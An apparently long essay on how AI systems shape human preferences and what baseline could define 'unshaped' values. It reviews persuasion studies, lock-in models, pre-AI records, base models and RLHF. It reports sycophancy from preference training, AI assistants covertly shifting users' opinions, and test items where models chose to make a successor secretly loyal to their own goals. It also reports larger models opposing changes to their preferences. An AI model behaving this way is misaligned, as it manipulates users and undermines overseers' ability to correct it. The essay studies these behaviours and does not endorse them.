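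The total budget has a different problem, because it counts a change again at every step the change lasts. If B is 1, a single shift of 0.1 uses up the budget in ten steps, even if the assistant never influences the student again. To stay within the budget after that, the assistant would have to move her back to the reference course.

Averages can also conceal influence. Suppose political views run from −1 to 1, and a user who would have stayed at 0 now has an even chance of ending up at either extreme. Her expected view is still 0, so the measure shows no influence. Comparing the full distributions, as Carroll and colleagues' definition does, would detect this change.

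Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of reference policy open, saying that it depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Minimal intervention may be right in some settings, while in education a human tutor may be the better comparison. But tutors differ. Some families expect an adult to give an 18-year-old firm advice about her career, and others would find that intrusive, so the same assistant could be within its budget in one home and over it in another. Choosing which kind of tutor sets the standard is therefore a decision about values.

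They also say that a baseline of no intervention is useful for limiting manipulation but inadequate where a person's life already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. An assistant that had no influence on Vasanti might leave her resigned to her husband's violence. The preferences a person would have developed without the AI are of some use as a check on it, because an AI company can't shape them to suit its product, but they are a much weaker guide to what would be good for that person.

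### Finding the natural course of real people

Once the student has used her assistant, nobody can observe how she would have developed without it. Researchers can still estimate the effect on a group by randomly assigning some people to go without a system. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study of users who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US election. Losing access reduced their news consumption and political polarisation, and increased their reported well-being. This is better evidence about real people than any simulation, but leaving Facebook isn't the same as never having joined, since former users may keep tastes and opinions they acquired there.

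As in the music market, we can't infer from a group average what one person would have wanted. To apply the average to the student, we have to assume that people like her would change in the same way. Carroll and colleagues state this assumption in their 2024 sketch of how an AI could learn the way preferences change. They assume that different people can be in the same cognitive state and that those states change by the same rules. This may be safe enough for predicting whether someone will tire of cat videos, but it is much riskier for the choice of a career, which can depend on the influence of one relative.

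Collecting more of the usual data doesn't help either. The 2022 paper's method learns how preferences change from the histories of people who have used earlier recommenders. With real data, its estimate of a natural course would describe how people respond to a random feed after other systems have influenced them. To learn what people wanted before any such system reached them, we would need evidence from that time.

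## Records of human preferences from before AI influence

Evidence of what people wanted before AI includes letters, diaries, opinion polls, school essays and film ratings. One proposal is to keep records from before AI systems were widely used and treat them as the reference for human preferences. These records already exist, so nobody has to simulate how a person's preferences would have developed without an AI.

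How old the records need to be depends on which kind of AI we are worried about. Recommender systems were choosing people's videos years before chatbots became popular, so an essay from 2021 may be free of chatbot influence but not of the influence of recommender systems. The records are worth keeping only if AI changes what people want, or at least what they say they want.

### Changed opinions

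In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to favour either a positive or a critical view of social media. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

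The participants then answered a survey without any assistant. In the group with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift in each direction was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant argued against their view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

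The best argument for keeping old records is that we can't fully rely on people to remember what they wanted before an AI influenced them. The researchers in this study waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view at the start might have committed people to it. The assistant had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

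A follow-up in Science Advances found a similar effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). The topics included the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even when people didn't accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias hardly helped.

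*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen, though its evidence isn't strictly causal. The participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw. A student who writes about her future with such an assistant could agree with every sentence and never consider the reasons it left out.

Conversation can have larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

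The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

### How long the changes last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them re-rated their attitudes. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In another of their experiments, the AI had persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

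Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned, ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat and were 6.8 two weeks later.

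A weakness of this design is that the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings toward the middle, where they tend to move anyway when people rate the same thing again. The control scenarios don't fully solve this problem, because their average rating was already near the middle and movements from the two ends could cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Still, with so few participants, the study is much weaker evidence about duration than the one by Hackenburg and colleagues.

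The best estimate is that most of the effect of one conversation fades within months and a little remains. That is only mildly reassuring about the student, who consults her assistant every day. A study of single conversations can't show whether the small lasting effects of a thousand conversations would add up or whether the later ones would add nothing new.

### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

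Suppose an AI tells the student that hospitals will soon hire far fewer doctors, and she switches to engineering. Her career preference has changed, but perhaps only because her beliefs about the job market have. She may still want secure work that helps people. If the claim was false, correcting it should bring her back to medicine. If it was true, a record of her earlier ambition shows what she wanted when she knew less.

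Much of what Hackenburg and colleagues measured could be of this kind, since the AI persuaded people mainly by supplying claims. The donations are harder to classify, because someone who gives more after hearing what a pound can do for a child may have a new belief about charity, a stronger concern for children, or both.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, come closer to measuring values themselves. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to complete a questionnaire on how much they prioritised values such as achievement, tradition and concern for others. Some participants discussed the second of three dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any value. The others instead read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had produced.

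People who had talked to an AI gave more priority to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference was close to zero by the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI. Because the comparison group also read AI-written text, the study measures what conversation adds and could miss an effect that both groups shared. Rahman and colleagues note that people's broader value hierarchies usually change over years, so the experiment was too short to detect such a change.

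A preference can also change without anyone arguing for the change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people used AI systems for a month, and some of these systems tried to build a relationship with the user. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking systems more engaging than ones that avoided a relationship, by 11 percentage points, but the appeal declined with use. They may have grown tired of it.

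There is good evidence that AI changes people's opinions, but little that it changes their values for long. Someone building an archive of human preferences might still want to start before researchers know whether AI has a lasting effect on values, because by then it will be too late to record values from before any change.

### Writing that misstates its author

AI can also spoil later records without changing anyone's mind. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question. They also compared how people and language models revised essays from 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when asked only to correct grammar. The models' revisions also shifted the essays in a common direction, while people's revisions were smaller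 and more varied.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), is more reassuring about content. Across more than 880,000 texts, they found that AI rewriting kept the core content but reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21–50%. The two findings are compatible if a rewrite keeps the topic and main points but softens the position. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes changes of that sort. When researchers asked language models to improve posts while preserving their meaning, the models shifted the posts in favour of gun control and feminism, for example, and against atheism and the death penalty.

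If a student asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph about wanting to be a doctor, the result may make her sound less torn than she is. This resembles what Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people hide their real preferences because of social pressure, except that she isn't hiding anything and may not notice the difference. An AI that later learns values from the paragraph will treat it as her own account.

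Surveys and paid ratings are exposed to the same problem, because a worker can submit a chatbot's answer. Peer review gives some idea of how much this could matter. Abdulhai and colleagues examined a recent AI conference where 21% of the reviews were AI-generated. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant. If human reviewers would have given the same papers the average human score, AI raised the overall average by about 0.21 points. This estimate is rough because the AI-generated and human reviews may have covered different papers. If a fifth of the ratings used to train a language model came from an older model, the new model would learn the older one's preferences as if they were people's.

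### The lock-in hypothesis

AI models learn from people and also influence them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested this influence. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time, and working with it increased their own bias.

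*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines where it leads when people and AI keep learning from each other. It defines "lock-in" as a state in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. In the paper's model, N − 1 people and one AI all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own noisy measurements and consults the AI, which has learned from everybody's opinions. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she and others told it earlier, so she counts the same evidence twice.

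Let λ₁ be how far the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how far each person trusts the AI, where 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. Confidence that goes from the AI to the people and back comes out multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimates then have no chance of settling on the truth. With 100 people and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the number is exactly 1. With trust of 0.2 it is 4, so after ten rounds the first guesses weigh about a million times as much as they did at the start.

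In the model, people never talk to each other or learn to discount the AI, and the AI has no other source of information. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources would counteract the effect, and that people may trust the AI less as the group grows. The model also concerns beliefs about a quantity with a true value, which the group can miss. There may be no such value for how much prestige should matter in a career. In that case, the model is at most evidence that people would converge on whatever opinions happened to be common early on. An AI that began learning values later would find near-unanimity and could easily mistake it for strong evidence of what people want.

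In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model play people who consulted an AI authority. Opinions on all four test topics ended up near one extreme. But the result is weak evidence about real people, because these were language models following instructions about how much to trust the authority.

The study's real data came from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The study measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to the older GPT-3.5. On each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, the trend turned downward. Among the heaviest 1% of users, analyzed individually, all six measures of variety pointed down, but only two significantly.

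The timing is some evidence that new versions caused the drops, because most other causes would act gradually. But the drops may also have occurred because people started using a new version for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

### Models trained on old text

Old records can't answer questions that nobody asked at the time. One way around this is to train a language model only on text from before a cutoff date and put the question to the model. A model with a cutoff in 2021 couldn't have picked up much from chatbots, provided that its developers dated the text correctly. (A modern edition of an old novel may have a modern introduction.)

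Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the 18 historical models in *ProgressGym* by taking Llama 3, a modern language model from Meta, and training it further on text from each of nine centuries. Modern ideas that Llama 3 had already learned could therefore still affect the models' answers. Researchers could ask models of different periods about children's duties to their parents and compare the answers. At best, this would show which answers are likely given each period's surviving writing, rather than what most people then thought. For much of those nine centuries, most people couldn't write, and those who could were disproportionately men with money or a position in the church. Text from 2021 also over-represents people who like posting their opinions.

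*ProgressGym* tests whether an AI can follow changing values, predict the next changes, and manage the feedback between its own influence and people's values. It is meant to stop AI from entrenching the moral blind spots of the present, and it does not use any of these periods as a baseline. On this view, the records are useful because they show how values have changed, and the values of any one date, including 2021, are probably wrong in some way.

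### An old record is still a shaped one

Pre-AI records pass the existence test more easily than any previous candidate, at least for whole populations. Whether an individual has such records depends on age. The student, who is 18 in 2026, was 13 in 2021, and the best record of her preferences from then might be a school essay about wanting to be a vet. Her aunt has decades of letters, while a child born this year will have no records from before AI.

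The records reveal only part of what people valued. They record behaviour, so the problem of separating a person's values from her mistakes applies to them too, and nobody can go back and ask a follow-up question. They also have gaps where the world has changed. No poll from 1990 could show whether people would want an AI that tries to be their friend, and the month-long study suggests that people's first reactions aren't a reliable guide either.

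The bigger difficulty is whether these records should have authority over what AI learns to value. Suppose a woman wrote in her diary in 1965 that she wanted to be a nurse. No AI had influenced her, but her school may have told girls that medicine was for boys. The diary would then record an adaptive preference, one shaped by the options she was told she had, just as it records her other preferences. Likewise, a survey of smokers from the 1950s records tastes that cigarette advertising had helped to create, and polls from a country with a state-controlled press record the effects of propaganda. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* includes belief in an earth-centred universe and support for slavery among its examples of what a population can lock in, and both were widespread without AI.

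A fixed record also goes out of date. The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* describes a hypothetical YouTube user, Gail, who liked archery and ukulele covers of game music before she started using the site. A recommender keeps an exact record of these interests and never updates it. Three months later, Gail is training for an archery tournament and finds the ukulele covers grating, so the recommender can't stay faithful to the record and still be useful to her. Similarly, an AI that always deferred to a society's values from 2021 would cause the lock-in that the archive was supposed to prevent.

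Updating the record would keep it current, but newer entries carry more of AI's influence. People who avoid AI could provide entries less affected by it. However, they would still read what others had written with AI, and anyone who avoids AI in 2026 is probably unusual in other ways.

These faults matter less for detecting influence. If opinions on the death penalty moved in the direction language models tend to edit people's posts, we could measure the shift against polls from 2021. The polls wouldn't show that AI caused the shift, since opinions on the death penalty also changed before there were chatbots. But without the polls, we might not notice the shift.

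Few people will read the archive directly. Language models have been trained on much of what people wrote before 2022, and they learn to predict that text before any rater corrects their output.

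## The language model before human feedback

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, could provide a baseline for human values or for the AI's own. It may be a cleaner record of human values than the chatbot developers later make from it, since nobody has yet rewarded it for answers that please a rater. Or the baseline could be the values the AI itself had before people trained it to behave like an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment Pretraining* that the usual focus on later training assumes the base model is a "relatively neutral substrate".

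### From predicting text to answering questions

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. An algorithm shows the model a huge amount of text and adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that comes next. If the resulting base model receives the first lines of an application essay, it continues them like a typical application essay. If someone types "Should I become a doctor?", it may answer, or it may add more questions, because many web pages list such questions together.

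The next step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely.

Human feedback training usually follows. To fit a reward model to raters' choices, developers typically assume that each response y to a prompt x has a score r, and that

P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

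where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a probability. This is the Boltzmann model again, with two options and β = 1. The training that follows usually also penalises the language model for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, relies on the same formula but skips the separate reward model.

Some developers also train on written principles. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model compares responses against a list of principles, and its judgments replace some human ratings. Whoever writes the list therefore directly influences the model's values.

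### Which stage changes the answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that models tuned with human feedback were closer to the opinions of liberal and well-educated people than base models were. Those models are long out of date, and comparing models before and after the later training can't show which part of it caused the shift.

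In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small base models through instruction tuning and preference training. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and reported 92% agreement.

Instruction tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. On immigration, tuning on WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, raised one model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Tuning on a different dataset, Alpaca, left the same model about as neutral as before but made it 15 points more supportive.

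These datasets were compiled to teach models to follow instructions, not to pass on a particular view of immigration. But 72.3% of the WildChat examples about immigration were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, which is known for cautious answers, so a model trained on them picks up that caution.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed the answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the winning and losing responses in these datasets mostly differ in length, tone or style, and seldom in the position they take. The researchers then generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response always won, DPO raised one model's support on immigration by 53 points, while an older method with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model had almost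 no effect. (Their description of the ordinary datasets as causing "minimal" change is a little generous, since one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points.)

Preference training mattered more in a study of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values rose during instruction tuning and fell during DPO. The longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the test, which used 43,960 queries that each involve an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. The base model scored as "unsafe", but this doesn't indicate malice, because a text predictor continues a harmful request much as it continues any other text. The test also partly measured how often a model refuses to answer, because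 the highest-scoring response for many of the safety-related values was a refusal.

Researchers disagree about how much preference training changes a language model, probably because they used different data and measures. They agree that instruction tuning changes it a great deal. A model that has had instruction tuning but no human feedback is therefore a poor candidate for an unshaped baseline, which leaves only the base model to consider.

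### Predicting what people do

If the base model is the better record of people, it should predict them better than the assistant does. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. It measured the probability each model gave to what participants did.

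Base models predict people better than their tuned versions do in almost every comparison. On average, instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations, and training for reasoning by 0.14. The gap has also grown. In the Qwen family, it went from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Tuned models also pick the right answer less often than base models do, which wouldn't happen if they were only too sure of the most common answer.

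This supports treating the base model as a record, though the differences are small. But Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model tuned on the results of psychology experiments. It predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks it had not trained on. Tuning models to be good assistants made them less human-like, but Centaur's tuning on data about people made it more human-like, so a model is not necessarily most human-like before any tuning.

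Predicting people's behaviour well is also different from identifying their values. In one of the experiments, people had to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and a participant pressed the "invented" key for "seaplane". A model that predicts people well should account for slips like this, but that doesn't mean it can distinguish them from deliberate choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to make that distinction.

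The student would gain even less, because the base model's advantage is in predicting people in general. Binz and colleagues gave models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, but this had almost no effect on predictions (between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). A base model might predict fairly well how 18-year-olds talk about medicine but still predict poorly what this student wants.

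### Many writers, no single ordering

Suppose we ask a base model what the student should want by giving it a text to continue. If the text is a personal statement for medical school, the model will write about a lifelong wish to heal people. If it is a post on a forum for exhausted junior doctors, the model will probably advise her to do something else. Both continuations are faithful to the people who wrote such texts. Those people had families, employers and admissions officers to please, which shaped both what they wanted and what they thought it wise to write down, and the model learned from what they wrote.

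Nor do the writers' preferences have to add up to one set of preferences. Take three groups of writers of equal size:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Medicine | Engineering | Music |
| Two | Engineering | Music | Medicine |
| Three | Music | Medicine | Engineering |

A model that reproduced these opinions in proportion would choose medicine over engineering, engineering over music, and music over medicine, each two times in three. Its preferences would be circular even though each writer's are consistent. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think something like it happens inside language models.

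Their paper is partly a criticism of an influential study that seemed to show the opposite. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. They asked in both orders, to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, and fitted a utility to each outcome. If x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

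P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better one set of utilities explained its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

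Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues guess is because they learn from overlapping pre-training data. If that is right, base models may already share a set of values. But the guess is untested, and developers also tune their assistants in similar ways, sometimes on data from each other's models. Few people would accept the shared values as a record of their own. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

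Chawla and colleagues doubt that a single ordering underlies such choices. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings. If choices come from one ordering plus random noise, and a model usually picks i over j and j over k, it must pick i over k at least as reliably:

p(i over k) ≥ max(p(i over j), p(j over k))

In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than noise could explain. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better.

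It is less clear that these orderings are different value systems. The small Olmo 3 model needed the equivalent of about 2.4 orderings for the car dilemmas but about 4.9 for judging which of two American cities has more people. City populations are not a matter of values, so some of the extra orderings must reflect confusion or partly learned facts. Chawla and colleagues also found on artificial data that their method becomes less reliable at five orderings.

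The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it looks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation on seven newer models and found that one ranking predicted 94.4% of choices it hadn't been fitted to. The remaining 5.6% could still follow a pattern. The paper also describes a "utility-behavior gap", in which the preferences models state in forced choices fail to work as incentives, so a consistent ranking may be of little use for predicting what a model will do.

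Even a model's judgments about someone else's preferences may be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied AI agents that ask a language model how much a person would pay for things. If the answers were consistent, a student who would pay $30 for one textbook and $20 for another would also pay $10 to swap the second for the first. They concluded that no single utility function could accurately summarise the models' answers.

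All these studies rely on a model following an instruction to choose or estimate. This suits assistants better than base models, so the studies are only indirect evidence about the base model. Developers train assistants to behave like one consistent character, and if even assistants need several orderings, it would be surprising if a base model had just one.

### Pre-training text that already contains assistants

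The base models behind the first chatbots learned from text that contained almost no conversations with chatbots. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) says that a model's default assistant character increasingly reflects pre-training data, because users write about their conversations with chatbots. Web pages also contain text written by assistants, which reflects the feedback those assistants received. A new base model can therefore learn the results of human feedback before anyone has rated its output.

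Developers also choose which human writing a model should resemble during pre-training, before any human feedback. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and ended base training with a phase known as midtraining. This phase used higher-quality text and included a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of multiple-choice questions to prepare the models for the format of later tests. Most of the models' training text came from a public collection that its makers had optimised heavily for performance on standard benchmarks.

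The newer Qwen base models nevertheless predicted people's behaviour better than the older ones, so whatever assistant text they absorbed hadn't made them useless as records, though other improvements may have hidden some damage. An older base model would have absorbed less assistant text, but choosing it for that reason means relying on the age of its text, which raises the same difficulties as using old records as a baseline.

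### What raters reward

If human feedback is a bad record of preferences, the base model has a better claim to be the cleaner one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that feedback often is a bad record. Raters sometimes have no opinion but must answer anyway, and sometimes they form a preference on the spot, as people do in experiments on constructed preferences. They may also understand the question differently from one another. A response to the student's worries about her grades could be "helpful" because it informs her, comforts her, or gives her something to do. Two raters who disagree about the response may want the same things for her and differ only over what "helpful" means.

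Ghafouri and colleagues tested for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random carelessness should mostly cancel out, so this is good evidence that inconsistent raters shift the results in a particular direction. But this doesn't show that the remaining raters are right. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may give inconsistent ratings because she cares about both, and removing her would make the data more consistent but lose real information about what people value.

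Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Preferences are least stable on contested and value-laden questions, which are the ones a baseline of human values would need to get right.

A more systematic distortion is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them. Raters only need to like agreement slightly for training to produce a lot of it. If training fully maximises the score r, with a penalty of weight τ for moving away from the earlier model π₀, the resulting model is

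π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

Suppose two replies to the student are equally good and equally likely, except that one agrees with her plan to study medicine. Raters pick the agreeable one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the agreeable reply becomes about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as the other, and the model gives it more than 99% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this, and a heavier penalty would weaken the effect. But a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model, so how often an assistant flatters people is a poor guide to how much they want it.

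This has happened in practice. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions a version of ChatGPT that became sycophantic because of training on human preferences, although its developers had meant to teach it good traits. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) report that training models to express particular values can also make them more validating and sycophantic, so a developer who trains a model to be empathetic may also teach it to flatter users.

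A base model can show approval-seeking before it receives any human feedback. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes points out that language models learn largely by imitating people, so we should expect them to behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Pessimists about alignment reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down in more powerful models. Byrnes doesn't take a side. Either way, a base model that continues the student's thank-you letter to her aunt will probably flatter the aunt, though no rater has rewarded it for doing so. Human feedback can amplify approval-seeking, but going back to the base model doesn't remove the approval-seeking learned from the training text.

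### Values of the model's own

The base model also matters because its dispositions might be the AI's own, with human feedback imposed on it later. Tice and colleagues found that these dispositions depend heavily on what the pre-training text says about AI.

They trained four versions of the same model. One learned from ordinary text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by other AI systems. These documents were about AIs that behave badly for one model and AIs that behave well for the other. Each model then answered 4,174 questions in the role of an AI assistant. In one question, the model had to design its successor and choose between making it follow its official goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action,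 first on topics that the extra documents covered and then on topics they didn't.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Covered topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time on covered topics, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good AIs. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad AIs did better than the ordinary one after this training. Perhaps examples of bad behaviour make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The models were small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different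 from acting in the world.

The base model's dispositions therefore depend partly on what people have written, including science fiction, news stories and papers by worried researchers. They are also easy to change. Adding 500 million tokens about good AIs, less than a thousandth of the total, at the end of base training was nearly as effective as adding them throughout. After later tuning, the rate of bad choices was 15.2% when the tokens were added at the end and 13.2% when they were added throughout. If the model's "own" values were whatever it had just before human feedback, a developer could give it different ones in the last 1% of base training.

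Before it receives any human feedback, a base model has already been trained on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, so comparing it to a newborn and the feedback to upbringing is misleading. The network is most like a newborn before pre-training, when its settings are random, but even then it has no preferences, whereas a newborn already has drives.

A better argument is that early dispositions are hard to remove, so feedback may only cover up what the model is really like. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training. This is certainly a practical reason not to rely on feedback alone. But pre-training involves far more text than later training, which may be enough to explain why its effects last. As with Brandt's test for desires, a disposition's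 resistance to change is weak evidence that it has authority.

The theories of autonomy suggest other tests of whether a desire is one's own, and none of them favours the base model. One test is whether one endorses the desire, but a base model will write a heartfelt endorsement or rejection of almost any value, depending on how the text begins. Another is whether one's preferences are coherent, and the evidence on that comes mostly from tuned assistants. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences, which looks a little like caring about one's own values, but this finding was also about assistants. An assistant is at least a fairly stable character whose preferences we can ask about. Its endorsements are still weak evidence, because developers trained it to give them, much as the hypnotist made the student wholehearted about medicine.

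Even if a base model had values of its own, they wouldn't determine what an assistant should help people do. If an AI had interests, that would be a reason to take them into account, but the student would still need an assistant that found out what she herself wanted.

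## Ways of aligning AI without an unshaped baseline

Suppose the student asks her assistant what a junior doctor's week is like. The assistant knows a lot about the night shifts and debt, and it predicts that an honest answer will probably end her wish to be a doctor. A soothing answer or silence would preserve the wish, at least until her first winter on the wards. Even if the assistant knew exactly which of her wants came from other people, it would still have to choose among these three responses.

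Some researchers think an AI can choose well without an unshaped baseline. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally manage to help each other acceptably even though nobody has a settled theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing. The proposals below replace the baseline with a judgment about how a preference changes, a vote among the person's possible selves, a standard for the assistant's role, or the results of public deliberation.

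### Judging how a preference changes

Nora Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how the change comes about, not by whether the new value is better. This restriction makes sense because it is hard to say which set of values to judge the change by. A student who gives up medicine, for example, may see it as a failure by her old values and an escape by her new ones.

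Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively to jazz until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley starts with no particular interest in jazz, but a recommender system keeps supplying videos about it. Ammann judges each change by how far the person determined the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By these criteria, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between, since nobody coerced Finley but the recommender may have encouraged compulsive watching.

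If the assistant answered the student honestly, her case would be close to Daniel's, because she asked the question and can check the answer with her aunt or stop reading. If it instead slipped a discouraging story about hospitals into her news every morning, her case would be more like Finley's, even if every story were true. Neither judgment depends on where her ambition came from.

Ammann's view also counts against the soothing answer, because that answer would obstruct a change the woman had begun to explore by asking. An assistant could even be at fault for planning her medical career so efficiently that she never came across anything else she might love. Ammann defends this concern partly with John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so need room to change their minds.

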